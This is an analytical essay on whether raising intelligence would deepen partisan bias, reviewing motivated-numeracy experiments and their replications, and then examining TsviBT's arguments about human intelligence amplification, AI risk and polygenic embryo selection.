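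Numeracy clearly helped people only when the correct answer suited them. Kahan and colleagues think that people start with a shortcut and stop if they like the result. If a conservative's first glance at the data suggests that the ban reduced crime, he looks again, and if he is numerate, he works out the proportions and finds that the ban increased crime. If his first glance suggests what he already believes, he doesn't go on to use his numeracy.

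However, none of the four numbers is negative. On average, the more numerate conservatives were about 12 points more likely to be right than the less numerate ones, and the more numerate liberals were about 21 points more likely. Even taken at face value, the experiment doesn't show that ability makes partisans wrong more often. But the more numerate partisans' advantage came mostly when the right answer suited their politics, so the two sides ended up further apart.

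Kahan and colleagues do not think these people were being foolish, because one voter's opinion of gun bans has practically no effect on the law, while a person who disagrees with friends and colleagues about it may lose their trust. Each person therefore benefits from believing what their group believes, although everyone would be better off if the whole country followed the evidence. This is a collective action problem, like the unpaved lane. In the Warwick games, higher scorers followed incentives more closely, which made them cooperate because their partners could punish cheating. If friends punish honesty instead, following incentives more closely would make a clever person more partisan.

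But most factual beliefs do not become signs of loyalty to a group. Americans are not divided by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and Kahan and colleagues expect better reasoners to be better informed about such questions. If they are right, enhancement would deepen disagreement on a limited number of subjects, possibly important ones, and reduce ignorance about the rest.

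### Attempts to repeat the result

Ballarini and Sloman soon reported that they did not find the effect while testing a way of reducing bias. A guest post on Kahan's blog, Cultural Cognition Project (2017), disputed whether their study really tested it. Kahan and Ellen Peters argued that a fair test needs a large sample that resembles the American public. This is reasonable, because high scorers are rare and a small study will include only a handful, but their rarity is also a reason to be cautious about the original study.

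Emil Persson and four colleagues ran a larger test, reported in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Preregistered means that they published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that works. Other researchers classify the result either as a failure to find the effect or as mixed.

The best test so far, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), met Kahan's demand. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand recruited 2,355 Americans from a high-quality national panel, after one of the original researchers had confirmed that it was representative enough. Each participant saw the original four numbers, presented as the results of a study of gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the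 table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but this partisan bias was no larger among better reasoners. The same increase in numeracy raised the chance of a right answer by 11.1 points when the answer was welcome and by 11.0 points when it was not.

On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was even reversed. Participants in the lower half for numeracy were 19 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited them, while those in the upper half were only 2 points more likely. This reversal could easily be chance, since only about 470 people saw each topic. The overall result is more convincing because it combines all five topics.

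Several other studies did not find that partisan bias grew with numeracy. McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, gave 2,799 people data about gun control across three studies. Participants were right more often when the data agreed with their politics, but neither numeracy nor mental effort changed this bias. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration policy. Ideology affected how people read the data, but the study found no sign that the highly numerate were more polarised. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a study of 1,114 people, found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in how they read tables about masks, lockdowns and vaccines.

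McKenna and Dunning also asked participants for their reasons, which tests Kahan's account more directly. If people calculate the shares only when they dislike their first impression, those who reached a correct and welcome answer should have had a valid reason for it. Participants were right more often when the correct answer was welcome, but usually without a valid reason. They had picked whatever comparison seemed to support their side. Anyone can do that, so it makes sense that the bias was unrelated to mathematical skill.

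The one independent success is *I'll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019), which found the effect among Australians judging the risks of climate change. With so many failures elsewhere, that result might be luck, or climate change might provoke stronger loyalties than other topics. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical critique of Kahan's account, calls the science "hardly settled". That is fair for the theory as a whole, but for the table experiment the failures now clearly outweigh the successes.

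Studies of news headlines give the idea more support. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether headlines were true. People who scored well on problems like the bat and ball were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but they were also more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics and reject those that did not. Earlier studies of headlines had disagreed about this, so the pooled result is stronger evidence than any one of them. It suggests that reasoning ability can improve someone's judgement while also strengthening their partisan leaning.

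Surveys point in the same direction. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes a survey of 1,267 Americans, conducted between February and July 2020, that included tests of vocabulary and skill with numbers. But a survey can't separate the effects of biased reasoning from those of knowledge. People with large vocabularies probably follow the news more closely, so they are more likely to know what their party thinks about a new disease.

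### More biased, or no less biased

Stagnaro and colleagues' result fits the work of psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own opinions. In one of their examples, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense*, Americans wanted to ban a dangerous German car from the road but were more tolerant of an American car with the same safety record. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed many experiments in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* and concluded that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence.

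This finding surprised them because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Stanovich says in the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* that students with higher IQs were "no less likely" to reason from their own point of view. He compared students within university samples, where scores vary less than in the population, so a modest relationship might not show up. But Stagnaro and colleagues found much the same thing in a national sample, so the narrow range of scores is less likely to be the explanation.

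People often confuse the finding that cleverer people are no less biased with the claim that they are more biased, but the two have different consequences. Suppose a study shows that a gun ban reduced crime, and 45% of the ban's supporters and 36% of its opponents interpret the numbers correctly. Then suppose everyone gets better at arithmetic.

| | Supporters who read it correctly | Opponents who read it correctly | Gap |
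|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45% | 36% | 9 points |
| After, if better reasoners are no less biased | 65% | 56% | 9 points |
| After, if better reasoners are more biased | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

These numbers are invented, though the nine-point gap is close to what Stagnaro and colleagues found. If bias stays the same, the two sides disagree as much as before, but most people on each side now understand the evidence. If bias grows, most opponents of the ban still misread the evidence, and the two sides are much further apart.

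The force-multiplier claim holds that enhancement leaves motives unchanged, so it requires only the weaker finding that partisan bias is unrelated to intelligence. Evidence that better reasoners are less attached to their own side would have counted strongly against it. Kahan's result would have added direct evidence that the same loyalty does more damage in a more intelligent person, but failed replications have undermined most of that evidence.

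A constant bias could still become more harmful. The participants in these experiments each studied a table alone and had nobody to persuade. A party strategist with greater ability and the same loyalty could write more misleading advertisements, or draw electoral boundaries that waste more of the other side's votes. The other party's strategists would presumably improve too, and both might end up like the two sisters with expensive lawyers. Nobody has measured this in an experiment like Kahan's, so the worry is plausible but there is little evidence for or against it.

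Presenting data differently can also help people reason without making them cleverer. When Yu and Opfer showed the data as shaded lines of equal length instead of a table, their participants' accuracy rose by 75%. Partisans on both sides became more accurate, and the improvement was just as large when the result was politically unwelcome. Bostrom and Roache count the World Wide Web as a form of enhancement, so they might count a good chart as one too.

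### Whether the bias is unreasonable

People may also have good reason to check evidence more carefully when it conflicts with what they already believe. If an accountant sees that a busy shop took £40 on a Saturday, she checks the figure, but if it took its usual £4,000, she moves on. She will catch more errors in the surprising figures, and nobody would call her biased. In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2022), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that what looks like political loyalty in experiments like Kahan's may be this kind of checking.

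Someone who has read for years that gun bans reduce crime has some reason to look twice at a table that seems to show the opposite. The second look will reveal any mistake in his first impression if he is numerate, but won't help if he isn't. Prior beliefs could therefore produce the whole pattern that Kahan and colleagues found, including the larger gap among better reasoners, even in people who don't care what their friends think.

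Some evidence supports this explanation. Of the 1,000 Americans in Yu and Opfer's experiment, 496 saw the gun data, and the researchers asked them beforehand what they thought about gun control and crime. The gap did not grow with numeracy when the researchers grouped people by party and ideology, but it did when they grouped them by their earlier opinion. This result is only suggestive, because Yu and Opfer registered their plan after collecting 429 responses. There is also a hint in the original experiment, where participants with average political views were 26 points more likely to be right when the data showed that the ban had increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggested that many people across the political spectrum expected such bans to fail.

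But prior beliefs do not seem to explain everything. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for participants' prior beliefs about the topic, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1, while prior belief had a separate effect of about 6 points. A few questions can't capture everything a person believes, so some of the remaining 8 points may also reflect prior beliefs. In the car example, though, both cars had the same safety record, so it is hard to see what reasonable belief would justify banning only the German one.

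The tasks also differ in how much people can reasonably rely on what they already believe. A participant in the table experiment only has to report what one study found, which she can do even if she thinks the study is wrong. Her prior beliefs may excuse her for not checking an answer she likes, but they don't make it correct. Someone judging a headline has little except prior beliefs to go on. The finding that analytical people lean more towards their own side's headlines is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty than the same pattern would be in the table experiment. The evidence for that pattern in the table experiment has mostly not held up.

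If the reply is right, it changes what we should expect from enhancement, because people who reason properly from different starting points should move closer together as evidence accumulates. Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that a gun ban reduces crime and a 20% chance that it increases it, while Ben thinks the reverse. They read a study whose result is three times as likely if the ban increases crime as if it reduces it. Each should therefore divide their odds that the ban reduces crime by three. Anna's odds fall from 4:1 to 4:3, or about 57%, and Ben's fall from 1:4 to 1:12, or about 8%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 49. After a second study with the same result, they would be at about 31% and 3%, a gap of 28 points.

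This works only if they trust the same studies. Suppose the result had a 75% chance of occurring if the ban increases crime and a 25% chance if the ban reduces it, but Anna thinks there is an even chance the researchers would have reported it whatever they found. For her, the report is then only 1.4 times as likely if the ban increases crime, and her confidence in the ban falls from 80% to 74%. Ben trusts the researchers and falls to 8% as before. They are now 66 points apart, further than when they started, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning. To bring their estimates closer together, somebody would have to show Anna that the researchers were honest.

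## A proposal to raise intelligence across a whole population

Showing Anna that the researchers were honest would take records, time and somebody she already trusts. Making everyone involved more intelligent would not speed this up much. The difference between problems that need thought and problems that need trust is central to two essays by TsviBT on human intelligence amplification (HIA), another name for cognitive enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, published in November 2025, he explained why he expected large gains in intelligence to make humanity safer. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he collected reasons to expect the opposite.

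In March 2026 he argued in *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026) that enhancement deserved far more money. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people looking for the most effective ways to do good, and readers argued with him for two weeks. He told them he had spent about a decade on AI alignment, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and had concluded that nobody is on course to solve the problem in time. He now works on enhancement, so he has a stake in the answer, although his list of objections to enhancement is longer than his case for it.

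He is considering gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, and his list of objections assumes that anyone can have them. He wants to reduce the danger that AI will kill everyone. He assumes this will happen if anybody builds an AI with general abilities beyond ours before researchers have solved alignment, and that people will keep trying to build one unless something stops them. Readers who doubt this can still apply most of his reasoning to any other dangerous activity that some people pursue and others try to restrain. He does not believe many of the objections as he states them, but a few give him "some real pause".

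### How much faster each activity would go

TsviBT's rule of thumb is that enhancement speeds up work held back by difficult ideas more than work held back by legwork or persuasion. By this rule, enhancement could do damage even while it helped everybody, if harmful activities sped up more than the activities that restrain them.

Invented shares make the effect easier to see. If thinking takes up 80% of the time in a project and everyone starts to think twice as fast, the thinking shrinks to 40% of the original time and the other 20% stays as it was. The project now takes 60% as long, so it goes 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as fast. A project that is only 20% thinking takes 90% as long, and goes 1.11 times as fast. For a project in which thinking takes a share *s* of the time, and people come to think *k* times as fast,

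speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It also limits the total speedup, because the work that intelligence doesn't speed up still takes just as long. However clever people became, the first project could never go more than 5 times as fast, or the second more than 1.25 times as fast.

| Activity | Share of time spent thinking | Time needed now | Time needed when people think twice as fast |
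|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a dangerous technology | 80% | 20 years | 12 years |
| Regulating it | 20% | 15 years | 13.5 years |
| Regulating it, if that takes more thought | 60% | 15 years | 10.5 years |

In the first two rows, regulators who would have finished five years early finish a year and a half late, though nobody has become less able or less honest. TsviBT calls this "regulatory escape", and a small change in relative speed can cause it. The same could happen with weapons designers and the diplomats who negotiate limits on weapons.

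The third row reverses the result, and nobody has measured the real shares. TsviBT's own case in favour gives a reason to take that row seriously. He says that nobody knows how to persuade almost everyone to leave a dangerous technology alone for a century, which suggests the problem is a lack of ideas. Cleverer people might also find ways to avoid some of the legwork, such as an inspection scheme that two governments can accept without trusting each other.

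Scientists often do important work in their twenties, while ministers and senior officials are mostly in their fifties or older. A generation enhanced as embryos would therefore enter research decades before it ran the government.

TsviBT also expects higher intelligence to benefit exploratory AI research, which he calls Blue, the most because it depends heavily on new ideas. This research would be the hardest to regulate because it can take place on ordinary computers. Red research, which scales up methods that already work in huge data centres, would gain less from better ideas, but its money and prestige could attract enhanced people.

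He thinks alignment research would benefit less from the extra ability than work on making AI more capable. Many teams can work on capability at once, testing their ideas by experiment. The alignment problems he fears most will appear only in systems not yet built, and researchers have to understand each obstacle before they know where to look next. Even speeding up both kinds of work equally would not help. If dangerous AI were 20 years away and a solution 30, doubling the speed of both would bring them to 10 and 15 years, so the solution would still come too late and the disaster would happen ten years sooner.

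### Rewards, early users and quarrels over access

Employers and voters tend to reward results that come soon. TsviBT objects that enhanced people would follow these rewards like everyone else, so most of the new ability would go into work that is rewarded quickly, and little into restraint whose benefits are distant and shared. He compares a society's long-term projects to a stag hunt. Fraud and injustice make people doubt that others will join in, so they look after themselves instead.

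The laboratory evidence fits the first half of this. Higher scorers in the repeated games followed incentives closely, so they cooperated only when it benefited them. In the stag hunt, the two groups did almost equally well, so greater intelligence may do little to restore lost confidence.

The earliest users may also be unusually willing to break rules, since cautious people would wait. TsviBT adds that other people's reactions could make this worse. Enhanced children who were persecuted might grow up hostile to society, and those who were admired might trust their own judgement too much because they had always been cleverer than everyone around them. Ordinary people would also find it harder to tell when enhanced people were mistaken or lying.

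This selection should weaken as the technology spreads. The first parents to use IVF in the 1970s were pioneers, and millions of conventional couples have used it since. But the first enhanced children would still reach senior positions before those born later.

Most of the worry on the forum was about conflict. A commenter, titotal, wrote that inventors don't control how a society uses their invention, and that groups who see others as genetically inferior have usually treated them badly. If Bulgarians took up enhancement and Romanians banned it, he expected Bulgarians to look down on Romanians and treat them accordingly. Another commenter, huw, thought even discussing the subject did harm, because of its association with eugenics and the people eugenicists persecuted.

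TsviBT replied that he opposes any pressure on people's reproductive choices and wants a diverse liberal democracy to develop the technology first and make it cheap. He also admitted that he had not investigated titotal's particular worry. Even nonviolent quarrels of this kind could do damage, because a parliament fighting over enhancement has less attention for other dangers.

### Capability without wisdom

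TsviBT's most general objection is that enhancement would raise one ability without raising wisdom, like giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. One commenter considered this the best argument against the whole idea and gave a practical reason to expect such an imbalance. Researchers can raise only what they can measure, and they have IQ tests but no accepted test of wisdom. The commenter thought wisdom might be easier to teach than intelligence, though harder to raise with drugs or genetics.

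TsviBT answers that good judgement is itself a difficult mental task, so cleverer people should be better at it. That is plausible for judgements that depend on foreseeing consequences, but less plausible for knowing when to stop or when to listen to someone who thinks more slowly.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and that almost none of them were trying to reduce the danger from AI. Ten years earlier, one could have explained this by saying they had never thought about the danger. The commenter argued that it now looks as if strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement would create more and harder strategic problems without producing many more people able to solve them.

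The figure of 11 million is probably too high, because the IQ scale is based on samples from rich, healthy countries. A bigger weakness in the argument is the assumption that inaction shows incompetence. A mathematician who ignores AI may have considered the danger and thought it small, or may prefer mathematics. To call that choice a strategic failure, one must already be sure that the danger is large and that individuals can reduce it.

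TsviBT still took the point seriously. He tentatively replied that strategic competence needs high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. In his view, extra IQ greatly helps people who have those traits. It can also partly make up for their absence, but inefficiently, as when someone with no natural feel for other people learns to understand them through hard study.

In the earlier example of a country with ten million adults, raising everyone's IQ by 30 points would increase the number above 145 from 13,500 to about 1,590,000. If one person in a thousand has the unknown traits at every level of IQ, the number who have those traits and an IQ above 145 would rise from about 14 to about 1,600. That would be a great gain if the country lacks people who can think of a good plan. But they would still be one in a thousand among the very intelligent, so the increase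 would not help if the problem is that clever people with poor judgement outnumber and outvote them.

### Why more intelligence might make people safer

TsviBT supports the proposal partly with the reversal test, which Rohin Shah had put to Worley. According to this test, if less intelligence would not make humanity safer, more probably would, because it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one. The argument doesn't work against Worley's view, since Worley thought that less intelligence would be safer.

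Part 2 contains a reply that does not rely on coincidence. Laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are, so raising or lowering intelligence would disrupt them. This is a good reason to fear a fast change but a weaker reason to fear a slow one, because institutions adapted to the present level of intelligence and could presumably adapt again.

In his most original argument, he starts, as Persson and Savulescu do, from the claim that harming is easier than helping, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He argues that because good results need more knowledge than bad ones, a shortage of ideas holds back good projects more than bad ones, so extra intelligence should help good projects more.

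Suppose a harmful project succeeds if two difficult steps go right, and a beneficial one succeeds if ten do. If each step has an 80% chance of going right, the harmful project succeeds 64% of the time and the beneficial one 11%. If enhancement raises the chance for each step to 90%, the figures become 81% and 35%. This makes the beneficial project more than three times as likely to succeed, and the harmful one only about a quarter more likely.

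TsviBT is right about the proportions, but the absolute risk may matter more. If a single harmful success would kill everybody, almost no benefit would justify raising its chance from 64% to 81%. Some harmful projects also have many difficult steps. Intelligence adds little to arson, which is already easy, but making a new virus is hard, and enhancement would raise the odds of that as steeply as the odds of a cure.

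He also expects greater intelligence to make people richer and healthier, and thinks people with more to spare become kinder and take a longer view. As evidence, he cites the past few centuries, when people came to live longer and, in his view, fought fewer wars. But industry, medicine and democracy grew together over that period, so it is hard to tell which of them made people gentler, or whether greater intelligence would do the same.

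If millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, there might also be less motive to build dangerous AI. On the forum, David T doubted this because he thought companies build AI because they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper and easier to control than any genius. TsviBT was not confident either way, but said that the promise of cures is one of the main arguments people would make against a worldwide ban. His argument is therefore more persuasive about public opinion than about companies' motives.

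Another forum reader, Tyler Kolota, applied the point about legwork to the benefits, suggesting that the world may be shorter of people to carry out existing ideas than of new ideas. A cleverer chemist won't save patients who die because nobody delivers an existing medicine. TsviBT answered that both are in short supply, and that nobody has worked out how to get existing ideas into wide use either.

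He also hopes that more intelligent people would see danger sooner. Someone who understands how viruses spread fears a used needle, even though the virus is invisible. Similarly, he thinks more intelligent leaders of AI companies would feel the danger of what they are building, and would find it harder to continue if most of the smartest people alive told them to stop. The experiments on political reasoning give this some support, since better reasoners read unwelcome evidence more accurately, though they were no less biased. But a company director who sees the danger clearly may still expect a rival to go ahead, and recognizing the danger does not solve that collective action problem.

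TsviBT gives the same reply to most of the remaining objections. If society steers clever people into harmful work, for example, he says that this is a hard problem and that solving it needs more intelligence. Even if this were true of every objection on his list, it would not be enough to justify enhancement, because the harm may arrive before the solution. He also suspects that some critics are insincere, since people who believed society turned ability to bad ends ought to be working to change that. This is unfair to them, because a person can recognize a problem without working to solve it.

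### Enhancement for everyone or for a few

In part 1, TsviBT argues that societies normally work because a majority restrains the few who behave badly. If only a few people have a powerful tool, some of them may use it to escape that restraint, and others may begin to misbehave because they can. If everyone has it, the restraining majority becomes stronger too.

Open access reduces the danger from unequal ability, so it works well against a swindler. It works less well against a weapon that one person could build, and may add to that danger, because it increases the number of people capable of building one, as Persson and Savulescu feared.

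TsviBT thinks that choosing recipients for their good character would be impractical and would cause justified conflict, especially with a technology that parents already use to avoid disease in their children. He considers open access the harder case to defend, so a good result there would count for more. But access is likely to be restricted in practice, which would favor people with money, and by his own argument that would be worse than open access. A forum reader, Riccardo Zucco, proposed a compromise in which a charity would pay for a person's enhancement if they also accepted moral enhancement. He conceded that somebody would have to decide what counts as a moral improvement.

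TsviBT accepts that rich and unusual parents would come first, and expects the price to fall until many families could afford it. He is not very worried that enhanced people would become a separate caste, because they would come from varied backgrounds and their abilities would overlap with everyone else's. He is right about small gains. If enhanced children averaged 106 and others 100, with the usual spread in each group, a randomly chosen enhanced child would outscore a randomly chosen child from the other group only 61% of the time. But he hopes for larger gains, and with a gain of 30 points the figure would be 92%, which makes his reassurance much weaker.

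People would probably also know who was enhanced, and in one experiment, learning each other's scores reduced trust between players. Part 2 describes a related fear that the first enhanced people might form a close community, stop correcting each other's mistakes and persuade everyone else to defer to them.

One country can also open access to the technology while another closes it or makes its use compulsory. Zucco expected dictatorships to impose useful traits on their citizens, and democracies to feel pressure to follow. TsviBT noted that dictatorships could already force couples to have their embryos tested and, as far as he knew, did not, but he admitted that the temptation would grow as the technology improved. He would oppose any research that made it easier to select children for obedience, and suggested that scientists could refuse to do it.

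### What reprogenetics can do now

Companies already sell a weak form of the technology. They test IVF embryos and give each a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) reports that parents can use such tests to choose embryos deemed "intelligent".

How much this adds depends on the number of embryos, how much they differ and how well the score predicts those differences. PsyPost's *How well can genetic scores predict IQ* describes a pooled analysis of nine samples in which the scores correlated with measured IQ at about 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Lin's *What do polygenic scores really predict* (2026) gives a figure of up to 18% for cognitive and educational outcomes.

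Such figures can overstate how useful the scores are for choosing between embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores partly picked up variants that were common in well-off families, which don't help in choosing between embryos of the same parents. The proper test is whether a score can tell siblings apart. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) applied this test to a new score, using 4,642 pairs of British siblings, and found that most of the predictive power remained. The effect was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36, or about 0.46 after correcting for errors in the intelligence test. The result needs independent confirmation because the score comes from Herasight, which RiotIQ's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* identifies as an embryo selection company.

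The best of ten embryos will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, and the scores of siblings spread about 0.71 times as widely as those of unrelated people. With a correlation of 0.46, the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is therefore

1.54 × 0.71 × 0.46 × 15 ≈ 7.5 IQ points.

| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain if the correlation is 0.25 | Expected gain if the correlation is 0.46 |
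|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 3.1 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 4.1 points | 7.5 points |

For comparison, Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, estimated about 3 points from a choice of ten with the best score available in 2016.

Real gains would usually be smaller than the table suggests. Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos, the chosen one may not lead to a birth, and the scores predict less well for people without European ancestry. The table's figures are also averages, so some chosen children would score lower than a child from another of the couple's embryos would have. Nobody has checked the predictions against the children born. *Foretelling the Future* reports that most of the data come from modelling. According to *PEStimate*, a paper on predicting disease risk, professional societies and clinicians have criticised the practice partly because its predictions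 cannot be tested by experiment.

Fertility clinics do not offer the screening as standard care. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies have warned it is not ready. Ishii wants policymakers to consider a ban, perhaps with a later exception for serious diseases that begin in adulthood. According to an opinion article in Live Science (2026), the United States has no rules on the practice, while Britain, Germany and France have banned it but left loopholes.

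Embryo selection would barely raise the average intelligence of a whole population. If 3% of a country's babies came from selected embryos and each gained six points, the average for that year's births would rise by less than a fifth of a point. Selection alone also can't reach the gains TsviBT has in mind. Even with the higher correlation, an expected gain of 30 points would require choosing from more than a billion embryos.

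Reducing lead poisoning is a much older approach than genetic enhancement, and it could do more to raise average intelligence. Kolota told the forum that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that works on this, can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. If that is right, no genetic method is nearly as cheap. Raising everyone's IQ by only three points would also nearly double the number of people above 145. TsviBT called it a fantastic intervention if the figure was true, but pointed out that the gain can't be repeated once the lead is gone.

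TsviBT is relying on stronger methods that nobody has yet used to produce an enhanced child. Scientists might grow eggs or sperm from stem cells, which would supply many more embryos, or make large numbers of edits and check the cells before using them. They might also select the best chromosomes from each parent. TsviBT thinks that $200 million to $1 billion could make gains of the size he wants technically possible within five to ten years. A commenter made what they called a wild guess of 50 years, expecting researchers to try mild changes on one generation before risking larger ones.

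Even on TsviBT's timetable, the first children would not turn 20 until the early 2050s, and Zucco objected that advanced AI might arrive long before then. TsviBT replied that bringing a solution forward by ten years is still worth something. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10% every year, humanity would have about a 1.5% chance of lasting 40 years and a 0.5% chance of lasting 50. A solution after 40 years instead of 50 would therefore raise the chance of survival by about one percentage point, provided that the enhanced generation used its intelligence to find one.
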